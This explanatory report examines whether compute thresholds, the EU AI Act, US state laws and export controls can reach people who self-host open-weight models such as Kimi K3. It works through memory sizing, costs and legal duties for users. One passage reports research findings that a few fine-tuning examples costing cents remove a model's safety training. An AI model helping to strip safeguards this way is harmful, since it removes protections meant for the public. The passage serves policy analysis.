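# Whether compute governance can reach inference on self-hosted models

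## What is self-hosted inference, and how much hardware does it take?

Self-hosted inference means running a trained AI model on hardware that the user owns or rents, without going through a model provider. Examples include a hobbyist running a chatbot on a gaming PC and a company running a large model on a server in its own building. This matters to governments because much of their AI policy works through computing power. They restrict who may buy advanced chips, and they attach duties to models whose training took more than a set amount of computation. Researchers call this approach compute governance, which means steering AI by tracking, allocating or restricting the chips and data centres it runs on. Nearly all of it is aimed at how models are made. It is much less clear what compute governance can do about a finished model that is public and already running on someone's own machine.

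### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer feeds in enormous amounts of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text a little better. The weights stay fixed after training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. Running the model is called inference. The program takes the user's text and uses the weights to compute an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

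Training and inference have very different costs. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes training as a large capital expense that a developer pays once per generation of models, and inference as a running cost that recurs billions of times over a model's life. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about chips. One training run takes far more computing than one answer, yet most of the world's AI computing already went to inference at the time because so many people were asking for answers. Although inference used so much computing in total, Sastry and colleagues estimated that a single running copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips.

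Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples. It changes the model's weights, and so how it behaves, and usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original.

Many leading developers keep their models' weights private. Others publish them, producing open-weight models, which Gomes (2026) defines in *The Open-Weight Paradox* as models that third parties can download, run and adapt. Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source. Govrin points out in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* that almost no open-weight release includes the training data or the developer's own tests, so downloaders can use and alter the model but cannot check how it was developed.

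A good example is Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which published the weights on 27 July 2026 for anyone to download. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and no earlier open-weight model was larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's description page, reports scores within a few points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on many benchmarks.

### What a provider can do, and what is left without one

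Users of a closed model never have access to its weights. They send text to the company, which runs the model on machines it controls and returns the answer. This lets the company ask customers to identify themselves, screen and record inputs and outputs, close the accounts of users who misbehave, and take the model offline if it turns out to be dangerous.

All of this depends on a provider standing between the user and the model. Runpod, a company that rents out AI chips, offers Kimi K3 in two ways. Customers can send prompts to an endpoint that Runpod manages, where each account has a rate limit and fine-tuning is unavailable. Or they can rent the bare machine and load the weights themselves, which lets them fine-tune the model and control every software setting. Runpod says the hardware is then the only limit on their request rate. These customers still have Runpod accounts, but a user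 who owns the machine doesn't need one, so there is no customer for a provider to identify or ban.

Some of a model's caution is in its weights, and some comes from filtering software around it. A downloaded model comes without that software unless the user adds it. These filters can be quite active. When Moonshot AI ran its own set of 80 coding tasks, some of which touched on cybersecurity, ten triggered what it calls GPT-5.6 Sol's "cyber guard", while Claude Fable 5 refused one and handed 13 to a fallback. Govrin, who runs an AI company and designs self-hosted systems for a living, reports that the behaviour of the Chinese model GLM differed by 15 points between two providers serving identical weights. He attributes the gap to the providers' filters but does not name the test.

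A downloaded model keeps its safety training, but the training is fairly easy to remove. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training with ten well-chosen examples and less than $0.20 of fine-tuning. He also cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and some minutes are enough. He fairly objects that the problem isn't unique to open weights, since Qi and colleagues did the same to a closed OpenAI model through the fine-tuning service OpenAI sold. But OpenAI could inspect those fine-tuning jobs and later restrict or close the service, which nobody can do when the weights are on a stranger's disk.

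A self-hosted machine has logs only if its owner keeps them. Govrin considers this a selling point because there is no vendor from whom a court could demand the records. An investigator has to know about the user first and then go to the user, whereas the provider of a closed model may notice something and report it.

Open weights also can't be withdrawn once others have copied them. Grogan argues that governments should want open weights for their own use, because no vendor can take away a capability whose weights the government holds. The same fact is a problem for regulators. If a developer discovers a month after release that its model gives real help with causing serious harm, it can delete the file from its own website, but every copy made in that month will still work.

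### Four places to run a model

Self-hosting covers four situations, and they differ in who else is around to see or stop anything.

A personal device is a laptop, a phone or a gaming PC. People buy these for many reasons, so a purchase is little indication of whether the buyer will run AI models. Gomes notes that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio now let people run compressed models on these devices, where cloud companies can't monitor their use.

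An owned server is a data-centre machine that belongs to a company, a university or a wealthy individual. It costs about as much as a house, and whoever sold it had the buyer's name and delivery address.

With rented chips, a cloud company owns the machine and the customer pays by the hour. No model provider is involved, but the cloud company has the customer's payment details and can cut off access. That doesn't necessarily mean it can tell what the customer is running.

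Finally, people can pool their home computers over the internet to run a model that none of them could run alone. In a pooled inference network, each computer holds a slice of the model and passes on its intermediate results, and no seller or landlord deals with the whole network.

### The memory arithmetic

Which of these places will do for a given model depends mostly on memory. The hardware has to read weights again for every token it produces, so the weights need to sit in memory that the chip can reach quickly. Their size follows from a simple formula:

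bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers have commonly stored each of a model's weights in 16 bits. Quantization reduces the number of bits per weight, which saves space but loses some precision. A model stored at 4 bits per weight takes a quarter of the space it takes at 16.

A model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, which is more than any gaming card has. At 4 bits it needs 30 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 billion bytes, or 15 GB. The top consumer graphics card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*. That leaves 17 GB for the model's working memory, which grows with the length of the conversation. A good laptop with 32 GB can also run the 4-bit model, but more slowly.

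For Kimi K3, the formula gives 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 TB. The actual file is larger, 1.56 TB by Runpod's measurement, because Moonshot stored most of the weights at 4 bits but left other parts at 16. The average is about 4.5 bits per weight. Holding the file in GPU memory would take 49 RTX 5090s.

Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of it is split into 896 blocks, and each token passes through only 16 of them, so the model uses about 104 billion parameters per token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but saves little or no memory, because the next token may need a different 16 blocks and all of them have to be readily available.

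NVIDIA's B300, a current data-centre chip, carries 288 GB of memory. Six of them hold the weights, and the standard server has eight, so one server is enough. Sources differ on how much room is left. Runpod estimates that roughly 800 GB remain free and that a user with modest needs could perhaps drop one or two of the chips. By contrast, *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from vLLM, whose software most of these guides use, says the model "can barely fit". Part of the difference comes from the memory totals used, as NVIDIA (2025) lists 2.1 TB for its own version of the server and Runpod counts 2.3 TB. Most of it probably comes from the intended use. Kimi K3 can take in up to a million tokens at once, but Runpod limited it to 128,000, with 16 conversations running side by side, which suits a small team. Runpod reports that Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more for a public service.

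Older chips work too, in larger numbers. Eight B200s, the previous chip model, have 25 GB too little memory, so SGLang's deployment guide, *Kimi K3*, specifies two servers of them or four servers of the still older H100. Hyperstack, another chip-rental company, had Kimi K3 answering questions on 32 H100s one day after its release.

Kimi K3 needs even less memory when compressed below 4 bits, as volunteers have already done. One such copy, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, needs about 875 GB by the formula, and Runpod mentions another of 594 GB. On the arithmetic alone, the second would fit in a single desktop workstation, described in *HP ZGX Fury Packs 748GB RAM And NVIDIA GB300 Starting At $132,000* (Leong, 2026), instead of four servers in a rack. Compressing a model this much reduces its quality, and Kimi K3 may perform poorly below 4 bits because Moonshot trained it to work at 4.

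Here is what the two set-ups cost and draw in late 2026.

| | A model of 30 billion parameters | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at about 4 bits | 15 GB | 1.56 TB |
| Hardware | one RTX 5090 | one server with eight B300s |
| Price to buy | about $5,000 for the card | roughly $570,000 to $680,000 |
| Price to rent | no need | about $87 an hour |
| Power at full load | about 575 watts | about 15 kilowatts |

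A shortage of memory chips has driven up both purchase prices. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, and TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026) put the average at nearly $5,000 in September, although Windows Central (2026) found a complete HP desktop with the card inside for $4,389.99. The server range in the table is an estimate based on *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026), which reported asking prices in China of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. The American seller Exxact had earlier listed a configured machine at $413,237. NVIDIA's biggest customers have heard that servers will cost over 15% more from early 2027, according to *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026).

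Renting makes a bigger difference than any of this. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price of renting a B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November. At that rate, eight of them cost about $4,200 for a weekend, less than the gaming card.

### Why training looked governable

Sastry and colleagues identify three functions of compute governance. Visibility means that a government knows who has large amounts of computing power and what they do with it. Allocation means changing who gets it. Enforcement means using the hardware to ensure that rules are followed. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* gives examples from their report. An international registry of AI chips would add visibility, grants and publicly owned data centres shift allocation towards useful projects, and physical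 limits on how chips connect to each other could help enforce rules. Export controls are also a form of allocation, since they restrict who can get chips.

The argument for governing chips rather than data, algorithms or talent is that chips have four properties the others lack. They are detectable, at least in bulk. They are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. They can be counted and their speed measured. And their supply chain is very concentrated, with a single manufacturer making most advanced chips. It also helps that there are few big buyers. In 2024 three American companies dominated the market for rented computing outside China, and most major developers either belonged to one of them or had a partnership with one.

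This case is strong for frontier training. Sastry and colleagues mention a cluster of 20,000 H100s that draws over 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and they cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class, those above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. That is few enough for an inspector to visit them all. But the case weakens on each property as the machines get smaller.

Detection is the first part of compute governance to fail. The server that runs Kimi K3 draws about as much power as a dozen American homes and takes up less than half a metre of rack height. Nobody would notice it from the electricity bill of an office building or a small factory. A gaming PC running a 30-billion-parameter model looks like any other gaming PC and uses less power than a kettle. Sastry and colleagues concede that even for big sites, finding the building does not reveal which models run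 inside.

Anyone can still count the eight chips in a server, but a count that small is weak evidence of what the chips are for. Twenty thousand chips wired together are used to train a large model or to serve a great many people, while a single graphics card might be used for a chatbot, video editing or gaming.

A government can keep a person from getting a B300 chip, at least for a while and at some expense, but it can't keep that person from getting a model's weights, because a file costs almost nothing to copy and the copies remain after the original is deleted. Restricting chips therefore can't stop people from running a small model, since they already have the hardware at home. US export rules deliberately exempted consumer chips to avoid burdening ordinary buyers, and Sastry and colleagues warned at the time that these chips might become powerful enough to defeat the purpose of the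 rules.

The supply chain remains the strongest basis for governance. It is as concentrated for graphics cards as for server chips, but the cards then go through shops and resellers to a vast number of homes, and no one keeps a list. Servers are easier to track. According to *Pyramid AI-Server HGX B300 mit acht Blackwell-Ultra-GPUs* (2026), when the German firm Pyramid put an eight-B300 server on sale in December 2026, it could deliver only with NVIDIA's approval. Someone upstream therefore learns who the first buyer is, but the final buyer may be someone else. The servers Ferreira wrote about were openly for sale in China even though the United States bans their export.

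Sastry and colleagues offer a serious answer to some of this. A model's effect on the world tends to grow with how widely people use it, wide use takes a lot of computing, and household hardware can't serve a frontier model to thousands of people efficiently. On that view, a private copy on one server has little effect, and anyone who wants to use it on a large scale will need enough chips to be detectable again. But they add two qualifications in their footnotes. Once the weights are public, wide use no longer requires any one owner to have many chips, because many people can each run their own copy. Some inferences also matter far more than others. Someone looking for the one missing step in a dangerous recipe may need only an afternoon's worth of answers, far fewer than the millions a spam campaign needs.

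## Do training-compute thresholds bind the person who runs a model?

Training-compute thresholds almost never bind the person who runs a model. A threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, and a developer who uses more than that number to train a model takes on legal duties. Someone who only downloads the finished model does not. The downloader may have other duties under the same law, but those depend on what they use the model for, not on the size of the training run.

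### How a threshold works

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed training-compute rules. Its main threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the current law. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so counts as a model "with systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

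The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers should estimate the total to within 30% before the main training run begins, and include later fine-tuning. The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a lot of data. The Commission doesn't normally consider a language model trained with less compute to be general-purpose.

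Kimi K3's training compute is very probably above the European threshold of 10^25 operations. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so Moonshot used about 6.2 × 10^11 operations per token and would have passed the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Several developers had already trained on that much text by 2025.

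Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties last for the model's whole "lifecycle", which the Commission reads as starting with the main training run and continuing for as long as the model is on the market and in use. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to ask it to recall a model from the market.

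The developer's duties therefore formally continue after the weights go online, but it loses most of its means of fulfilling them. Moonshot can keep testing Kimi K3 and reporting what it finds, but it can't repair or recall copies that others have downloaded.

### What the AI Act does with open weights

Under the Act, a model's "provider" is whoever develops it and places it on the European market, whether or not they also run it for customers. According to the Commission, uploading weights to a public repository counts as placing the model on the market, and the uploader, not the website hosting the file, is then the provider. This applies to Moonshot even though it is in China.

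Article 53(1) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators, write documentation for companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from the two documentation duties, and under Article 54(6) their providers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. The copyright policy and the summary are still required because, as the European Commission points out, publishing the weights reveals little about the training data.

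An open-weight model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it without paying. Research-only licences do not qualify, nor do licences that require a separate agreement above a certain number of monthly users. A provider whose model has systemic risk loses the exemption. If Kimi K3 is above the training-compute threshold, Moonshot must provide the full documentation, appoint a European representative and meet every obligation in Article 55, much as it would if it had kept the weights private.

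Article 2(12) also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under the banned practices in Article 5, or need the labels and notices in Article 50. A "system" is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as a chat window, so this exemption mostly helps people who publish free software. The important provisions for home users are Articles 2(10) and 3(4). The Act puts duties on a "deployer", a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, but these provisions exclude anyone using one in a personal, non-professional activity.

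A developer can try to avoid the whole regime by clearly excluding the EU when it releases a model elsewhere. The Commission then shifts the provider's duties to whoever builds the model into a system and puts that system into service in the EU. This is one of the few ways a company could take on a developer's duties without training anything, but it wouldn't give those duties to a person chatting with the model at home.

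### When does someone who modifies a model become its provider?

People who run their own models often fine-tune them, and the Act has no rule for when this makes them providers. Under the Commission's guidelines, the general test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

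Training on a token takes about the same compute whether someone is building a model or modifying it, so the modifier of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach one third of the original compute after roughly five trillion more. If the original total is unknown and impossible to estimate, the test instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. An eight-B300 server would need more than ten years to do that much computation at 10^16 useful operations a second, a fair guess at its speed. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

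Someone who does exceed the threshold has to document only their own changes and the data they used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model counts as having it too, and the person who modified it must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55.

The amount of computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with ten examples. Even at a thousand tokens each, those examples total 10,000 tokens, 500 million times fewer than five trillion. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the general test leaves room to argue that removing a model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, however little compute it takes. But the Commission justifies the figure by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee what such large modifications will do. This suggests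 that the original provider is still responsible for considering small modifications before it publishes the weights.

### One model in Lyon

Suppose a hobbyist in Lyon, a translation agency with six employees and a public hospital all download the same 30-billion-parameter model. Its licence meets the Commission's conditions. The developer would have needed about 55 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so assume training stayed below that threshold and the developer has to provide only a copyright policy and a training summary.

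**The hobbyist**, who runs the model on a gaming PC for fun, has no duties under the Act, even for some uses that it otherwise bans. The EU's amending law of July 2026, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). But the ban on *using* such a system covers only deployers who do so deliberately, and a private person is not a deployer. Read literally, it does not cover someone who makes these images at home for himself. Prosecutors would have to rely on criminal law, which the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) expressly leave available.

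If the hobbyist starts charging for work done with the model, the personal exemption no longer applies.

**The translation agency** is a deployer because it uses the model professionally. Article 4 requires it to take measures to support its staff's "AI literacy", roughly their ability to use AI sensibly. Before the Omnibus softened this duty, the agency had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as best it could, but now it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level. It may not use the model to infer its employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It must label deepfakes, and it must label AI-written text that it publishes to inform the public unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

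Ordinary drafting and translation for clients carry few obligations beyond this. In its FAQ, the European Commission puts most AI systems in a minimal-risk group with no specific obligations. It cites an estimate from when it drafted the Act that 85% of systems would be in that group.

If the agency builds a customer chatbot on the model and puts it on its website under its own name, it becomes the provider of an AI *system*, though still not of the model. It must make sure that visitors know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and that the output carries a machine-readable mark. Under Article 2(12), the open-source exemption doesn't remove these duties.

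**The hospital** has the same duties as the agency if it uses the model to summarise letters. It has many more if it uses the model to decide which emergency patients to see first, because Annex III of the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. The hospital will then have to monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, report serious incidents, tell staff and patients about the system, register its use, assess the effects on fundamental rights and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Those logs replace some of the records that are lost when no outside company runs the model.

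The hospital probably also becomes the provider of the triage system. Under Article 25, whoever turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties, such as managing risks and showing before use that the system meets the Act's requirements. The original provider normally has to help with documentation, but not if it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

The high-risk duties have not started yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, explains that the Omnibus delayed them by 16 months for uses listed in Annex III, which moves the hospital's date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, which can include medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the Omnibus did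 not suspend or delay the rules for general-purpose models, and that it left the 10^25 threshold and the open-source exemption unchanged.

If all three replaced their model with Kimi K3, their own duties would stay the same, and only the developer would have more duties.

### California, New York and a revoked executive order

The American laws set the threshold ten times higher than the EU's and reach users even less. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or begun to train such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model on one server uses far less, so on the natural reading they are not a frontier developer. SB 53 has no equivalent of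 the EU's one-third test.

A frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act now follows the same design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 while complaining that it imposed broad obligations without enough detail. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the main differences from California's law are a shorter deadline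 for reporting incidents and a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services to handle the reports.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Who is bound | provider of the model | developer, with more duties above $500 million revenue | developer, with more duties above $500 million revenue |
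| Deadline for incident reports | "without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Duties from the threshold for someone who only runs the model | none | none | none |

Both states count publishing weights as deployment, because they define "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying. A developer who publishes a frontier model must therefore produce the transparency report. But the required safety plan has to cover security only for unreleased weights, since legislators seem to have accepted that nobody can secure weights once they are public.

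President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations, which US export law later used. Companies training a model above it had to tell the federal government about the training, their protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. The order also required reports from owners of very large computing clusters, whatever they ran on them. This was the closest any of these rules came to binding someone for having hardware, but the cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second, hundreds of times what an eight-B300 server can do by the most generous count. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

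### Can a user buy capability after training?

Critics object that training is no longer the only way to make a model more capable. A model can write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and often does better for it. A user can also ask the same question many times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

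1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, fifty independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of finding the right answer and the user can recognise it. Someone looking for a software flaw can run each attempted attack and see whether it works. Each check of a laboratory procedure may take days and use up materials, so fifty candidate answers could be little better than one.

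European law counts inference toward a model's training compute only when it contributes to training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the ten best, the computation for all 100 counts. None of the computation counts when a user generates 100 samples and picks from them to get a better answer, because the total covers only computation done before deployment.

Adding users' inference to the total wouldn't help either, because inference uses far less compute than training. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 30 billion active parameters needs roughly 6 × 10^14 operations to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. A user would need about 17 billion such answers to reach a threshold of 10^25 operations. A gaming card that writes 50 tokens a second could produce fifty of them in under three hours. A threshold low enough to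 cover that use would also cover everyone who uses a chatbot.

The critics are therefore right that training compute understates what a self-hosted model can do when its user gives it more time to reason. But training-compute thresholds can still help identify which models to examine first, because a better-trained model usually makes better use of extra reasoning too.

### What happens when smaller models catch up?

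The other common criticism, which is harder to answer, is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take less than 10^25 in three and a half years, and a developer could publish a model with it without crossing any of these thresholds. Developers also have some room to stay under a threshold deliberately, because they estimate the total themselves and it leaves out some computation that improves models.

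Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scores within a few points of the leading American ones, is quite possibly not a frontier model under California or New York law. By the same approximation as before, Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, several times more than developers have usually reported. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, so K3 may still have reached the threshold.

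Defenders reply that thresholds are a first filter for developers and were not designed to police users. The official texts support this. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy, but chose it because developers can estimate it fairly easily, even before training, when there is no finished model to test. The California Legislature wrote that it wanted to follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. It also conceded that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. In Europe, the Commission can change the threshold, add benchmarks or designate a smaller model directly.

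This is a good defence of thresholds for closed models. A closed model's developer still runs it after it passes the filter, so regulators can go back to the developer when users find a new way to get more out of the model. With open weights, regulators have only one chance to act, before publication, and a developer whose model falls below the threshold may never have had to test it for catastrophic risks.

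The EU also judges a model against other models rather than by what a user can do with it. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to rise over time. A model that could help someone attack a hospital's network in 2026 may no longer count as advanced in 2029. It will still be able to help with the attack if the network hasn't improved, and by then it may run on a much cheaper machine.

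## What do export controls do about open weights and the chips that run them?

Export controls do almost nothing about weights that are already public. The United States has tried once to control model weights with a general rule, which exempted every model whose developer had published the weights. Chip controls do more because they make servers expensive and hard to get in some countries, but they allow exports of gaming cards to most of the world. These controls apply only to exports. An American company that buys a server in Ohio and runs Kimi K3 on it for its own use needs no export licence, because it exports nothing.

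### The one US attempt to control weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The framework is usually called the AI Diffusion Rule.

US export law uses a list of goods, software and technology in which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The rule added ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning. Exporting these weights required a licence, and for most countries the Bureau would apply a presumption of denial. Recipients based in 18 friendly countries and territories, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, did not need a licence if they met certain security conditions.

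The entry also covered closed weights produced abroad using advanced chips made with American technology. A foreign developer that trained on NVIDIA chips could therefore need American permission to send its own weights to a customer.

The Bureau justified this strictness by pointing to how easily weights spread. A terrorist group that obtained a model's weights might keep the model's capabilities permanently, and after a single leak, further copying would be difficult to stop.

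### Why published weights were exempt

That argument applies even more strongly to weights that anyone can download, but the rule did not cover them. A note to ECCN 4E091 exempted "published" weights, which in export law roughly means weights made available to the public with no restrictions on passing them on. A developer needed a licence to give closed weights to one Brazilian company, and probably would not have got one, but could publish the same weights to the whole world, including Brazil and China, without a licence.

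The exemption also covered people who fine-tuned open models using no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. An eight-B300 server doing 10^16 useful operations a second would take about 63 years to reach 2 × 10^25.

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted open models because it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It also thought the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now", because independent researchers could use open models to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies had built many of the best translation tools on them. The Bureau promised to keep watching the risks.

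The gap in ability between open and closed models has since become fairly small. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. He adds that most of the capable open models are Chinese. The United States could claim authority over some of them because of the chips used to train them, but a Chinese company has little reason to ask the US government for permission before it publishes the weights.

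A second exemption covered closed models weaker than the best open one, since there was little reason to steal them when a better model was free. This made the American control depend on what foreign developers published, but the extent is unclear because the rule's explanation and its legal text differ. The explanation exempts closed models that are "less powerful" than the best open model, while the legal text exempts those trained with fewer operations than it takes to match that model. Moonshot quite possibly trained Kimi K3 with fewer than 10^26 operations, in which case others can match it with fewer than 10^26 too. Under the legal text, Kimi K3 would then not have exempted any closed models, because the rule never controlled models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

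### Chip limits sized for training

The rule's other half covered chips, which it measured in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

Advanced data-centre chips needed a licence to go anywhere in the world, with exceptions. One exception let a single buyer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, unless the buyer was in or headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In H100s, that is

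26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700

The Bureau of Industry and Security considered 1,700 H100s too few to be a significant security risk, because training the most advanced models takes far more. But that is a lot of hardware for inference. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, so 1,700 could run 53 separate copies, and the buyer could order another 1,700 the next year.

The Bureau based the larger limits on training as well. A data-centre company that passed its security review could have up to 5.06 billion TPP in one country by 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. The Bureau set such limits by estimating how large a cluster the biggest training runs would need, and it meant to keep these companies about a year behind.

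Even the condition on rented computing covered only training models, not running them. Buyers in the friendly countries had to certify that they would not rent companies from outside those countries access "sufficient to train" a model covered by ECCN 4E091.

China is the main exception. Since October 2022 the Bureau has restricted exports of even small numbers of advanced chips to China, because it concluded that military and intelligence services could use them. This reaches inference, at least on paper, because a company in Shanghai needs a licence to import even the one server it needs to run Kimi K3.

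Smuggling undermines chip export controls much faster when the chips are for inference than for training. Thirty-two smuggled H100s would make up less than 0.2% of a 20,000-chip training cluster, but they are enough to run Kimi K3. Ferreira found B300 servers on sale in China at marked-up prices, which suggests that the ban had made self-hosting much more expensive there without preventing it.

### Why gaming cards get through

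The main threshold for a controlled chip is 4,800 TPP, and the best gaming cards are above it. NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations per second, using 4-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. TPP doesn't count the gain from the shortcut, so the figure halves to 1,676 trillion. Multiplying 1,676 by 4 bits gives about 6,700 TPP.

Based on speed alone, the card would need a licence, like an H100. But two licence exceptions cover chips above the threshold unless they are "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter". Under the first, exporters could send gaming cards almost anywhere without a licence. The second applies to China and the other embargoed countries, and requires the exporter to notify the Bureau at least 25 days before shipping and include a data sheet showing how the chip is designed and marketed. Both exceptions are older than the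 Diffusion Rule, which extended the first to more countries and required more information in notices under the second.

This is how the Diffusion Rule would have treated three purchases by local companies with no special status:

| Purchase | TPP | Buyer in the UK | Buyer in Brazil | Buyer in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 6,700 | no licence | no licence | 25 days' notice |
| 32 H100s, enough to run Kimi K3 | 506,000 | no licence, but a certificate | no licence, but a certificate | licence, normally refused |
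| 20,000 H100s, enough for a large training run | 316 million | no licence, but a certificate | licence, within a national limit | licence, normally refused |

The data-centre test depends on how the manufacturer sells a card, so it treats a buyer who plays games the same as one who runs a 30-billion-parameter model. Officials reviewing a notice for China also considered whether the chip could read memory at more than 1,000 gigabytes per second. This is more relevant to inference, because memory speed largely determines how fast a chip can produce tokens. The RTX 5090 reads 1,792 gigabytes per second. But reviewing new shipments to China doesn't affect the cards people already have at home.

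### What is left of the rule

In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although lawyers often describe the announcement as a repeal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including ECCN 4E091. The American control list therefore no longer has an entry for model weights, open or closed.

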